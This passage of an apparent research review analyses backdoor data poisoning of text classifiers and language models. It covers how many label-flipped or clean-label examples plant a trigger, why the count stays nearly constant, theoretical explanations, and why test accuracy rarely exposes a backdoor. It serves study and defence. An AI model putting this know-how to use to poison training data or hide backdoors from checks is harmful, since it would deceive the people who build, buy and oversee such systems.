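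Their percentages are shares of one class, whereas most other studies use shares of the whole training set. If the two classes are equal in size, 5% of the positive reviews is 2.5% of the training set. The 20 label-flipped examples, which they report as 0.2% of the negative class, are about 0.1% of the training set.

Even at one poison rate, clean-label attacks can succeed almost completely or fail. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) compared several kinds of trigger at a rate of 2%. As a baseline, they put the trigger into randomly chosen examples that already had the planted label. They used a version of SST-2 with 6,920 full sentences, so 2% is 138 examples. On their 22,500 IMDB training reviews, it is 450. These are the baseline success rates with two of the triggers:

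| Model | Rare word, SST-2 | Rare word, IMDB | Writing style, SST-2 | Writing style, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.1% | 6.5% | 28.0% | 81.7% |
| DistilBERT | 86.5% | 7.7% | 27.0% | 65.3% |
| RoBERTa | 33.7% | 6.1% | 21.3% | 76.7% |

The rare word didn't work on IMDB, even though the training set contained three times as many poisoned examples as SST-2. Its success rate was 6.5%, and an unpoisoned BERT gets about 7% of those reviews wrong anyway. Writing style worked better on IMDB than on SST-2 in all three models. Length may explain the difference. The IMDB reviews average 234 words and the SST-2 sentences 19, so a single word is a much smaller part of a review, while a style runs through all of it. Kirci and Gursoy didn't test this explanation.

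Some of their other results probably reflect failed training rather than resistance to poisoning. On a dataset of hateful and harmless comments, two of the attacks on BERT and three on RoBERTa had a success rate of zero. In all five cases the model's accuracy was 86.0%, as one would expect if it had failed to train and gave every comment the same label. DistilBERT did train properly in the two settings where BERT failed, and there the attacks succeeded on 100% and 42.7% of the test comments.

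### One phrase, many tasks

A company may fine-tune one language model for many tasks at once, with examples from many contributors. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) asked whether poisoned examples in some tasks would affect the others. They trained models on ten datasets, five about sentiment and five about toxic language, with about 500 examples from each. They spread between 20 and 400 examples with flipped labels over five of the datasets, to teach the models to treat a trigger phrase as a sign that a text was positive or harmless.

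They then tested the models on 13 tasks that were not in the training data, four about sentiment and nine about problems such as hate speech and attacks on people's identity. For each task, they put the phrase into texts that deserved the negative label. Models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters mislabelled nearly all of these texts, while accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. A moderation system with this fault would let through abuse that contained the phrase, even if nobody had tampered with the moderation examples.

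With 100 poisoned examples, the success rate was about 40% for a model with 770 million parameters and close to 100% for two larger models. Those 100 examples made up about 2% of the roughly 5,000 training examples, a much higher rate than in Wallace and colleagues' experiment. Training ran for ten epochs, so each model saw every poisoned example ten times. Wan and colleagues found that more epochs made the poison more effective.

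Wan and colleagues concluded that larger models are easier to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, point out that this conclusion rests on three model sizes from one family, without error bars. In Wan and colleagues' second experiment, which tried to make the models useless on inputs with the trigger, the largest model was the least affected.

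Bowen and colleagues ran a larger test with 24 language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. Larger models generally learned the unwanted behaviour faster, although Google's Gemma 2 models probably showed the opposite trend. Only one of their three experiments involved a backdoor, and they call its evidence suggestive but inconclusive. In the other two, they trained the models to answer harmful requests and to express a political bias, without any trigger.

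### Count or rate?

Suppose 50 poisoned examples are enough to plant a backdoor in a training set of 1,000, and the owner then adds 99,000 clean examples. If the attack depends on the poison rate, the attacker now needs 5,000 poisoned examples to keep that rate at 5%. If it depends only on the number of poisoned examples, the original 50 still work, even though they are now 0.05% of the set.

Experiments with one training set can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their rate matters more, because the two rise together. Gupta and Krishna's results hint that the number does. Fewer than 300 label-flipped examples were enough on both SST-2 and MNLI, although their MNLI training set was more than six times as large. But the tasks differ, and 300 is only an upper limit for each.

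In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data separately. The work was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models they tested generate text instead of choosing labels, but some of the planted behaviours are close to a choice between two answers.

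In one fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Each example appeared once, and the poisoned ones were scattered at random. The researchers trained five models for each setting and compared the median success rates, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little even with a hundred times as much clean data.

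The backdoor was also specific to the trigger. Souly and colleagues examined one model they had trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. When a request contained a similar phrase instead, the model refused 93% of the time.

Souly and colleagues then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer English questions in German when the trigger was present. At every training set size, the attack required between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time.

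| Training set | 50 to 90 examples as a poison rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% to 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.05% to 0.09% |

Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results. If b is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the training set, then

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^b).

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives b ≈ 32 when n is 1,000 and b ≈ 37 when n is 100,000, so the attacker needs about five more examples when the training set is a hundred times larger. These values of b are unreliable, since the experiments needed 50 to 90 examples, and Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas could fit the same data. The formula is useful mainly for showing how weakly n affected the number of examples needed.

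In the much larger pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model read about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for making good use of a given amount of computing power, so the largest model read more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which trained the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

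Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the generated text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by over 200 at every model size, and the models wrote normally without the trigger. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

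In this comparison, the larger models were also trained on more text. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, as Bowen and colleagues' results suggest, and this could have cancelled out the effect of the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The backdoor again appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. In all, they trained 72 models, three for each of the 24 combinations.

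The count varied slightly with model size. Anthropic's summary of the work shows that with 250 documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor last and most weakly. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart. Perhaps 250 is close to the minimum for this backdoor, where small differences between models matter more.

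Souly and colleagues checked the result with another model and another behaviour. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining with text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%. Whatever the poison rate, the attack had similar success in models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The main exception was that models needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into the same batch.

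For a safety classifier, a 2026 study found that a few dozen poisoned examples sufficed whatever the size of the training set.

The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant when only the amount of clean data changes, but it can differ between models and tasks, and it also depends on the learning rate. With a training set of 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to 16 times its lowest setting, and the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. Adding 99,000 clean examples had a much smaller effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo also needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains the model.

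A poison rate can therefore be a misleading measure of safety. Even if at most 0.1% of the training data is poisoned, a set of 100,000 examples could contain 100 poisoned ones, more than GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn the language switch. Collecting more data also gives an attacker more opportunities to contribute some of it.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The table below gives the main results. Each arrow goes from accuracy without the poison to accuracy with it. The last two rows are about text generators, so they have no classification accuracy.

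| Experiment | Model | Training set | Poison count (rate) | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, phrase present | RoBERTa-base | SST-2, 67,439 | 50 (0.07%) | 100% | 94.8% → 94.7% at worst |
| Same, phrase absent | RoBERTa-base | SST-2, 67,439 | 50 (0.07%) | 49% for one phrase | 94.8% → 94.7% at worst |
| Gupta and Krishna, label-flipped | BERT-base | SST-2, 60,614 | under 300 (0.5%) | about 100% | 95.4% → 95.4% |
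| Same, clean-label | BERT-base | SST-2, 60,614 | almost 3,000 (5%) | about 100% | 95.4% → 95.3% |
| Same, clean-label | BERT-base | MNLI, 392,702 | 1,500 (0.4%) | about 100% | 84.3% → 84.3% |
| Raghuram and colleagues, label-flipped | FLAN-T5-small | Yelp and IMDB, about 20,000 | 20 (0.1%) | 100% | – |
| Kirci and Gursoy, clean-label, rare word | BERT | SST-2, 6,920 | 138 (2%) | 93.1% | 90.7% → 90.3% |
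| Same | BERT | IMDB, 22,500 | 450 (2%) | 6.5% | 93.0% → 92.6% |
| Wan and colleagues, label-flipped | Tk-Instruct, 770 million | Ten datasets, about 5,000 | 100 (2%) | about 40% | unchanged |
| Same | Tk-Instruct, 3 and 11 billion | Ten datasets, about 5,000 | 100 (2%) | nearly 100% | unchanged |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,000 to 100,000 | 50–90 (9% to 0.05%) | over 80% | normal without trigger |
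| Same, pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion | 20 tokens per parameter | 250 (0.0035% to 0.00016%) | gibberish at every size | normal without trigger |

The best-supported claim is that a small number of label-flipped examples can plant a simple backdoor. Different research groups found this with different models and datasets, and most of the success rates are too high to be accidents of one training run. The exact counts are much less certain, because researchers usually tried a few round numbers and reported one that worked. An attack reported with 50 or 100 examples may have needed fewer.

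Few of the experiments were repeated many times. Wallace and colleagues tested only three phrases because each one required training dozens of models. Wan and colleagues saw results fluctuate between runs, for example when they gave the 11-billion-parameter model 200 poisoned examples. When they averaged three runs of the 3-billion-parameter model, success rose fairly steadily with the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues ran each Llama setting five times, but for GPT-3.5 Turbo with 100,000 examples they ran most counts once and the rest twice. The comparison between count and rate is therefore weakest for that model at the largest training set, where it matters most.

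The researchers also chose simple triggers, mostly a fixed word or phrase, and the choice affected the success rate. When Raghuram and colleagues poisoned 5% of the positive reviews in SST-2 with three different single words, the success rates were 71%, 85% and 94%. Three words are too few to show how well a typical word would work. Real attackers might also care about a particular product or person, which would give them less freedom to choose a trigger.

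In most of these studies, the attacker also knows the task and perhaps the kind of model, and the test texts come from the same source as the training data. The success rate can be lower on other texts. Raghuram and colleagues' 181 clean-label examples gave 99.2% success on SST-2 but 73% to 85% on three other sets of reviews. A real attacker would also have to get the examples past any checks on the data, and these experiments don't include such checks.

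Souly and colleagues list further limits of their work. They studied a narrow set of behaviours, and more complicated ones might need more poisoned examples. They also didn't establish whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive the training that developers normally do afterwards. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern continues in models larger than 13 billion parameters. These gaps are serious for claims about the largest language models, but they matter less for text classifiers, because a classifier is usually smaller and the planted behaviour is just a wrong label.

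Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited less by how many examples they could insert than by whether they could get any into a training set. Writing 50 film reviews takes an afternoon, but how hard it is to get them into a training set depends on how the data is collected.

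## Why can so few examples move the decision boundary?

Fifty poisoned reviews are a tiny share of a training set of 67,000, but if no clean review contains the trigger phrase, they are the only training examples that do. Even a toy model with a single trainable weight shows why this matters.

### One weight for the phrase

Let the logit for "positive" be

z = b + w·t,

where t is 1 if a review contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't, and b sums up the rest of the text. For a plainly negative review, take b = −4, which means a 1.8% probability of "positive". Thousands of clean reviews have already settled b, so only w can change. It starts at zero.

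Suppose we now add k plainly negative reviews that contain the phrase but are labelled "positive". The gradient of the loss with respect to w is (p − y)·t. Clean reviews lack the phrase, so t and the gradient are both 0 and these reviews do not change w, whatever their label. Each poisoned review increases w in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.98 at the start.

With nothing to hold it back, w would keep growing, and even one poisoned review would change the answer in the end. Real fine-tuning stops after a few epochs and often includes a small penalty on large weights. As a stand-in for both, add a penalty of w²/2 to the summed loss. Its gradient is w, so training settles where

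k·sigmoid(4 − w) = w.

Here sigmoid is the function that turns a logit into a probability, and sigmoid(4 − w) is the remaining error, 1 − p, on a poisoned review. The solutions give these probabilities for a new, plainly negative review that contains the phrase:

| Poisoned reviews (k) | Weight w | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 3.32 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
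| 20 | 5.08 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 5.99 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 8.11 | 0.98 |

At k = 8 the phrase exactly cancels the rest of the review, so the review lies on the decision boundary. Each further example adds less, because the model already gives the planted answer and the error that drives training is shrinking.

The figure of eight depends on the penalty. Doubling the penalty raises it to 16. At the original penalty, a review with b = −6 would need 12 instead of 8. More importantly, the equation does not include the number of clean reviews, so the probabilities are the same with a thousand clean reviews as with a million.

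### Clean reviews that contain the phrase

Clean data does affect w if the phrase occurs in it. Suppose the training set also has m plainly negative reviews that contain the phrase and have the correct label. They pull w down in proportion to p, so the balance becomes

k·sigmoid(4 − w) − m·sigmoid(w − 4) = w.

With 50 poisoned reviews, ten of these counterexamples lower the probability of "positive" from 0.88 to 0.75. Fifty lower it to 0.46, and the model classifies the review correctly again. At a probability of exactly 0.5, the equation reduces to k − m = 8, so the attacker needs eight more poisoned reviews than there are counterexamples. Against 50 poisoned reviews, 42 counterexamples therefore bring the probability down to 0.5, which no number of reviews without the phrase would do.

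This makes a phrase that is common in ordinary text much harder to plant. It helps less when someone suspects poisoning, because they need to know the phrase to write counterexamples. A few chance counterexamples don't remove the effect. In Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment with actors' names, the names still had some influence when a fifth of the reviews containing them had the other label, as expected if the effect depends on the surplus of one label over the other.

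### When the count becomes a rate

In the toy model, the penalty stays the same however large the training set is. A training program may instead minimise the average loss plus a fixed penalty. Multiplying both terms by the number of examples, n, gives the equivalent problem of minimising the summed loss plus n times the penalty.

Suppose the penalty grows in proportion to n and equals w²/2 at n = 1,000, so that eight poisoned reviews are again enough to reach the boundary. At n = 100,000 the penalty is a hundred times larger and the attacker needs 800, so the threshold is 0.8% of the reviews at both sizes. Fifty poisoned reviews among 100,000 would raise the probability of "positive" only from 0.02 to 0.03.

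Which version is closer to real fine-tuning depends on what limits the growth of the weights. Weight decay, the usual penalty, shrinks each weight slightly at every step. With a typical setting of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.00002, it shrinks a weight by only about 0.1% over three epochs on SST-2. The more important limit is the number of times training uses each poisoned example. Three epochs use each one three times, whether the training set has a thousand examples or a million. How far the poisoned examples move w then depends on how many there are, the number of epochs and the size of each step.

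This account fits the measurements. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed depended much more on the learning rate than on the amount of clean data, and Wan and colleagues' poison worked better when the model trained for more epochs. These results show that clean data without the trigger does little to undo what the poisoned examples have taught, but they do not show that a transformer works like the toy model.

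A transformer has no weights used only for one phrase. The words of "James Bond: No Time to Die" occur in other reviews, and the attention layers use the same weights for every text. A gradient step on a clean review therefore slightly strengthens or weakens the model's response to the phrase. This may be why the counts are nearly, but not exactly, constant.

The toy model also cannot explain why Wallace and colleagues' poisoned examples worked even when they shared no words with the phrase. In the model, t is 0 for such examples, so they would have no effect on w. They did affect RoBERTa, presumably because a change that fits one text carries over to others with similar internal vectors. A transformer could also fit the poisoned reviews without using the phrase, by memorising each of the fifty by its other words. The phrase would then have no effect on new texts. Because the attacks succeeded,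 fine-tuned models presumably usually learn to use the shared phrase instead.

### Why correct labels weaken the poison

In clean-label poisoning, the added reviews are plainly positive, so b = +4 and, from the rest of the text, the model already gives the correct label a probability of 98.2%. The remaining error is only 0.018, so the gradient on the phrase's weight w is initially 1/55 as large as it is for a mislabelled review.

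The balance is now k·sigmoid(−4 − w) = w. Fifty clean-label examples raise w to 0.53, which gives a negative review with the phrase a 0.03 probability of being positive. With 3,000 examples, the probability is 0.26. It takes about 12,000 clean-label examples to reach the boundary, compared with eight mislabelled reviews.

The difference between using correct and incorrect labels is smaller than this suggests. Gupta and Krishna needed only about ten times as many examples on SST-2 when the labels were correct, and 181 clean-label examples were enough for Raghuram and colleagues.

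Two features of real fine-tuning probably narrow the gap. The classification head starts with small random weights, so the model initially gives most reviews a probability near 0.5. The error on a clean-label example is then about 0.5 instead of 0.018, and the trigger phrase can gain some weight before the model has learned to use the rest of the text. The Adam optimiser may also strengthen the phrase's effect, because it divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients. If only the trigger phrase uses a weight, a small gradient can move that weight almost as far as a large one.

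### How clean data can strengthen the poison

The toy model assumes that clean reviews have already fixed b. Without them, training on the poisoned reviews could change b as well. Suppose the training set contains fifty poisoned reviews and nothing else, and b can rise under the same penalty as w. Then b and w each rise by 3.3. The model now assigns "positive" a probability of 93% for a negative review with the phrase and 34% for one without it, so it has partly learned that negative reviews are positive. Clean negative reviews without the phrase prevent this by keeping b low, so the model can fit the poisoned ones only by raising w.

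Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean data of this kind makes a backdoor much stronger. In one experiment, they first trained a small network normally to classify handwritten digits, reaching about 97% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white trigger patch in one corner and the label 7, together with 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch.

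The researchers then put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits that had not been poisoned. The network called 9.8% of them a 7. When the fine-tuning data also included 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure was 60.5%, averaged over 20 runs. When the test images had no patch, the network called at most 0.3% of them a 7. More training on the poison can't explain the increase, because every run had the same number of steps. The network saw each poisoned image about 38 times without the extra clean data and only about 8 times with it.

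The clean images had to resemble the poisoned ones. When the researchers added 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead, the error rate was 6.2%.

On the digits 0 to 4, by contrast, the network almost always answered 7 when the patch was present, with or without the extra clean data. Without that data, it also classified 83.5% of the unpatched 0s to 4s as 7. For these digits, the clean data made the existing error depend on the patch.

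Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which fits a linear model by squared error and adds a penalty on the squared coefficients. Let T be the part of the planted behaviour that the fit assigns to the task (here, seeing a digit from 0 to 4) and G the part it assigns to the trigger. Every poisoned example contains both features, so only the sum T + G matters for fitting it. With k poisoned and n clean examples, the expected cost is, up to a constant,

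k(1 − T − G)² + (a + q·n)T² + c·G².

The constants a and c are the penalties on the task and the trigger, and q measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. A digit's shape takes up much more of the image than a small patch does, so the network can fit the data with a moderate change in its response to the shape. Clarke and colleagues therefore assume that a is much smaller than c.

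Setting the derivatives to zero divides the behaviour between T and G in inverse proportion to their penalties. Without clean data, nearly all of it goes to the task. Each similar clean example makes T more costly, because the example contains the task feature without the planted behaviour. The cost of G stays the same. Solving for G gives

G = 1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + q·n)).

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned examples and closely matching clean data (q = 1), those constants give:

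| Clean examples | Share assigned to the trigger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 76% |
| Unlimited | 77% |

The last row is the limit 1/(1 + c/k), which depends on the number of poisoned examples but not on the poison rate. With 500 poisoned examples, the limit would be 25%, regardless of the amount of clean data.

This limit corresponds to the toy model. In both, clean data has already determined the model's response to everything except the trigger, and the poison count works against a fixed penalty. Clarke and colleagues' experiments also cover the earlier stage, when clean data is scarce. An ordinary sentiment dataset is far past that stage because it contains thousands of clean negative reviews. Adding more would make little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed, which agrees with the near-constant counts Souly and colleagues found.

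The two accounts also concern different kinds of input. The toy model's new review is negative, like the poisoned ones, so it resembles the digits 0 to 4. The rise from 9.8% to 60.5% occurred on inputs that share only the trigger with the poisoned examples. For a sentiment classifier attacked on its usual inputs, I expect clean data mainly to confine the error to inputs containing the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues point out a similar effect in theories of animal learning. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, if two cues always appear together, a strong association between one cue and the outcome limits the association that forms with the other. Showing the stronger cue without the outcome weakens its association, and the other cue's association can then grow.

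Enough clean data can reduce the effect. In the digit experiment with only 50 poisoned images, the error rate on patched digits fell from 13.0% to 9.3% when the researchers increased the number of clean images from 5,000 to 9,000. With 9,000, a batch of 64 contained less than half a poisoned image on average. The regression model has no batches and doesn't predict this drop. But poisoning can work with even fewer poisoned examples per batch. Wallace and colleagues' poison worked even though only about one in 42 batches of 32 examples would have contained a poisoned one.

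A suspicious set of examples may look harmless when tested alone, because a model fine-tuned only on those examples may not learn the backdoor they would produce in the full training set.

### Spare capacity

Changing the weight w in the toy model does not affect the answer on any review that lacks the phrase. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) generalize this freedom into a condition for backdoors.

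Some groups of inputs practically never occur in ordinary data, such as negative reviews containing a strange phrase. For a type of model that can label ordinary data correctly, the memorisation capacity is the largest number of separate groups of this kind to which the model could give any combination of labels while staying correct on ordinary data. A model with a capacity of zero has no room for a second rule.

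Manoj and Blum prove that, under their definition of success, a backdoor is possible exactly when the capacity for inputs with the trigger is at least one. If the capacity is k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once.

A linear classifier shows both cases. Suppose each input is a list of 768 numbers, but ordinary texts vary along only 100 independent directions. The other 668 directions are free, so a trigger along any of them can have its own weight. Suppose instead that ordinary inputs fill a solid region around the origin in all 768 directions, and that the boundary must pass through the origin. Any tilt of the boundary would then mislabel some ordinary inputs, so the capacity is zero and any backdoor would reduce accuracy.

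Manoj and Blum's proof gives a number of poisoned examples that is enough for the attack however much clean data there is. The poison rate can therefore become vanishingly small as the clean set grows. This extends the toy model's conclusion to a much wider range of models, provided that the learner fits its training set perfectly.

However, the theorem does not explain why a few dozen examples are enough. The number it gives grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a type of model can label in every possible way. For a network with 110 million weights, the VC dimension could be in the millions or more, so the guarantee is far too loose to predict a count of 50. The strict definition also limits the theorem, because an attacker may accept a backdoor that lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point.

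A large transformer almost certainly has the capacity to learn a backdoor, since many possible phrases never appear in ordinary reviews. A backdoor may need very little of that capacity. Clarke and colleagues used low-rank adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, to teach a language model to answer in German when a prompt contained a certain name. They also trained a single model with five such backdoors, each linking a different name to a different language.

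### Fixed and learned features

The toy model takes the feature t as input, whereas a neural network has to learn its own features. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) ask whether learning features makes poisoning easier.

Seddik and Seddik model each class as a cloud of points. The attacker takes a share r of one class, shifts those points in a chosen direction by a distance s, which represents the strength of the trigger, and gives them the other label. Seddik and Seddik then compare two classifiers. One is linear and uses the original coordinates. The other can also learn a new feature, the square of a point's position along some direction.

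For the linear classifier, the poisoned points tilt the boundary by an amount proportional to r·s. The trigger moves a new point a distance s in the same direction, so it changes the point's score by an amount proportional to r·s². If the attacker poisons 100 times fewer examples, s² must be 100 times larger to produce the same change, so the trigger must be ten times stronger.

The other classifier learns a squared feature along the trigger's direction, with a coefficient proportional to r·s². On a new point with the trigger, the squared position is about s², so the effect on the score grows with r·s⁴. With one-hundredth as many poisoned examples, the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times stronger (the fourth root of 100) to have the same effect.

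Feature learning lowers the trigger strength an attack needs to reach its highest success rate, but doesn't raise that rate. With or without feature learning, the attack has a negligible effect on clean accuracy when the poison rate is small.

In tests on synthetic data, with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger strength of 5, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with feature learning and 33% without it. Clean accuracy was 93% in both cases. On handwritten digits with a weaker trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it, but clean accuracy was also higher with feature learning, at 97% against 85%. The digit result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger as well as the synthetic one does.

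Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned examples needed to attack large language models. I think this claims too much, because their formulas depend on the poison rate. If the attacker keeps the same number of poisoned examples while the clean data grows a hundredfold, the poison rate falls by a factor of 100, and the trigger must become 3.2 times stronger. If the trigger's strength stayed fixed, the attack would eventually fail as the clean data grew.

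The toy model differs from Seddik and Seddik's in its clean data. In the toy model, t is exactly zero for any clean review that lacks the phrase. In Seddik and Seddik's model, clean points vary at random along every direction, including the trigger's. Nearly all of them therefore affect the weight on that direction, and together they act like a penalty that grows with the dataset. A real phrase probably lies between these two cases. Its exact wording may be absent from the clean data, but the transformer's vectors for it overlap with those of other phrases.

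To measure how trigger strength depends on the poison rate, Seddik and Seddik generated artificial points with the same averages and spread as pairs of image classes, such as handwritten 3s and 8s. They also trained small neural networks on images, and learned features again allowed weaker triggers. None of the tests used text, and it isn't clear what a phrase 3.2 times stronger would be, since a review either contains the phrase or doesn't.

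The analysis also simplifies by assuming that the learned feature points exactly along the trigger (after adjusting for the spread of the data). When training chose the direction in one setting, its alignment with the trigger was between 0.64 and 0.95 of the maximum, depending on the strength. That is close enough for the main argument to hold in the model.

### What tests on transformers have found

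Neither Manoj and Blum nor Seddik and Seddik tested their theory on a transformer, and the toy model's equation is only an illustration. Experiments on transformers have examined only parts of the explanation, such as when the model learns the trigger and which components it uses.

*Setting the Trap* (2023) reports a test of how easily a classifier can learn a trigger from RoBERTa-base's internal vectors. The researchers poisoned 5% of the examples in SST-2, froze the network and trained a small classifier on the output of each of its twelve layers. The classifiers on layers 1 to 4 fitted the poisoned examples after about 500 steps, roughly a quarter of an epoch at a batch size of 32. In these lower layers, the trigger was easier to learn than sentiment. This makes sense for a single unusual word, because the pretrained network already represents the word and a classifier only has to connect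 it to a label.

*Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) describes two stages of fine-tuning on poisoned data. The model mainly learns the task in the first stage and the trigger in the second, so stopping early can help prevent the backdoor.

The two findings are compatible, because a trigger can be easy to read from the lower layers and still have little influence on early training if few examples contain it. The gradient may also explain why the model learns the task before the trigger. Before the model has learned the task, a mislabelled review has an error of about 0.5. Once the model confidently classifies the review as negative, the error rises to nearly 1, so the gradient pushes the model hardest towards other features that predict the label after it has mostly learned the task. For clean-label poison, this push should be strongest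 early in training, because the error shrinks as the model improves. Neither paper tested this explanation.

*Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies BERT, RoBERTa and two smaller related models. It describes a backdoor as the memorisation of one element of a text, such as a word or a sentence structure, instead of a whole training example. Memorisation was stronger when the element appeared more often in the training data, which supports the idea that repetition across examples ties the trigger to the label. But the paper defines frequency as a share of the training set, so its result can't separate the effect of the number of examples containing the element from the effect of their proportion.

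There is also evidence that triggers reuse existing parts of the network, which the toy model leaves out by giving the phrase its own weight. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined text generators with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters whose pretraining had included a trigger for switching languages. It compared the attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that mattered most for processing the trigger with those that normally encode the output language. The reported overlap works out to between three and six shared heads in the two top-ten lists. Since such models have hundreds of heads, chance would rarely produce so much overlap. If a backdoor can reuse the parts of a network that already produce a behaviour, the model has less to learn from the poisoned examples. A sentiment classifier also has existing parts for predicting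 "positive", but this experiment did not test one.

*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) comes closest to testing fixed features in a transformer. Its experiments included fine-tuning the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 on poisoned data with part of the network frozen. Freezing just one of the small networks that follow the attention layers significantly weakened the backdoor, though it might not remove it completely. This agrees with the view that learned features help an attacker, but freezing weights also reduces what the model can learn in general. These experiments do not test Seddik and Seddik's formulas.

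Of the theories discussed here, Clarke and colleagues' regression account has the most direct support from experiments on transformers. They gave Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, an instruction to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for prompts containing the name "Michael". Then they fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. A copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. A copy whose training also included 100,000 lists written without the instruction answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name and to none of the control prompts.

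The regression account predicts that training on poison alone will shift the internal vectors slightly towards German on every prompt, while adding clean data will produce a large shift only when the name is present. Clarke and colleagues found both patterns. On prompts with the name, the copy trained with clean data shifted six times as far towards German as a copy trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone. On control prompts, the shift in the copy trained with clean data was almost at right angles to the German direction. They compared only two fine-tuned copies, and the task was text generation rather than classification.

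Some results don't fit the regression model. With Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller language model from Google, 50,000 poisoned lists were enough without any clean data, although the formula predicts almost no effect at any count. The optimiser also mattered. With the same poisoned and clean data, Gemma answered in German up to 98% of the time after training with AdamW, a common version of Adam, but never after training with plain gradient descent, which doesn't rescale the steps. The regression model doesn't include an optimiser, so it can't explain this difference. Clarke and colleagues note that the runs with plain gradient descent may have trained too little.

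## Can the fault be detected before the model is used?

A buyer can look for a fault in the model's test results, in the training data or in the trained model itself. These searches work fairly well for faults that affect many texts, such as a common annotation artefact. A backdoor planted with a few dozen examples is much harder to find, and most published detection rates come from experiments with far more poisoned examples.

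### Test results

Measuring accuracy on ordinary texts is unlikely to reveal a fault triggered by a rare phrase. Suppose the phrase occurs in one text in 100,000. A test set of 10,000 texts has about a 10% chance of containing it, and a tester would need about 300,000 texts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. If the phrase occurs once in the smaller set and the model gets that text wrong, accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. A classifier with 95% accuracy already makes about 500 errors on such a set, and its score varies by about 0.2 points by chance between test sets of this size. The largest drop that Wallace and colleagues measured, from 94.8% to 94.7%, amounts to about one of the 872 sentences in SST-2's validation set.

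Test data often come from the same supplier as the training data, which makes faults harder to detect. Suppose a buyer receives 67,500 examples, 50 of them label-flipped poison, and sets aside a random tenth for testing. About five poisoned examples land in the test set with their planted labels. The model learns the trigger from the other 45 and gives the planted answer on the five in the test set. The scoring program counts these answers as correct, so the backdoor slightly raises the score. Artefacts have the same effect on a much larger scale, which is why McCoy and colleagues had to write a separate test set to expose the word-overlap shortcut.

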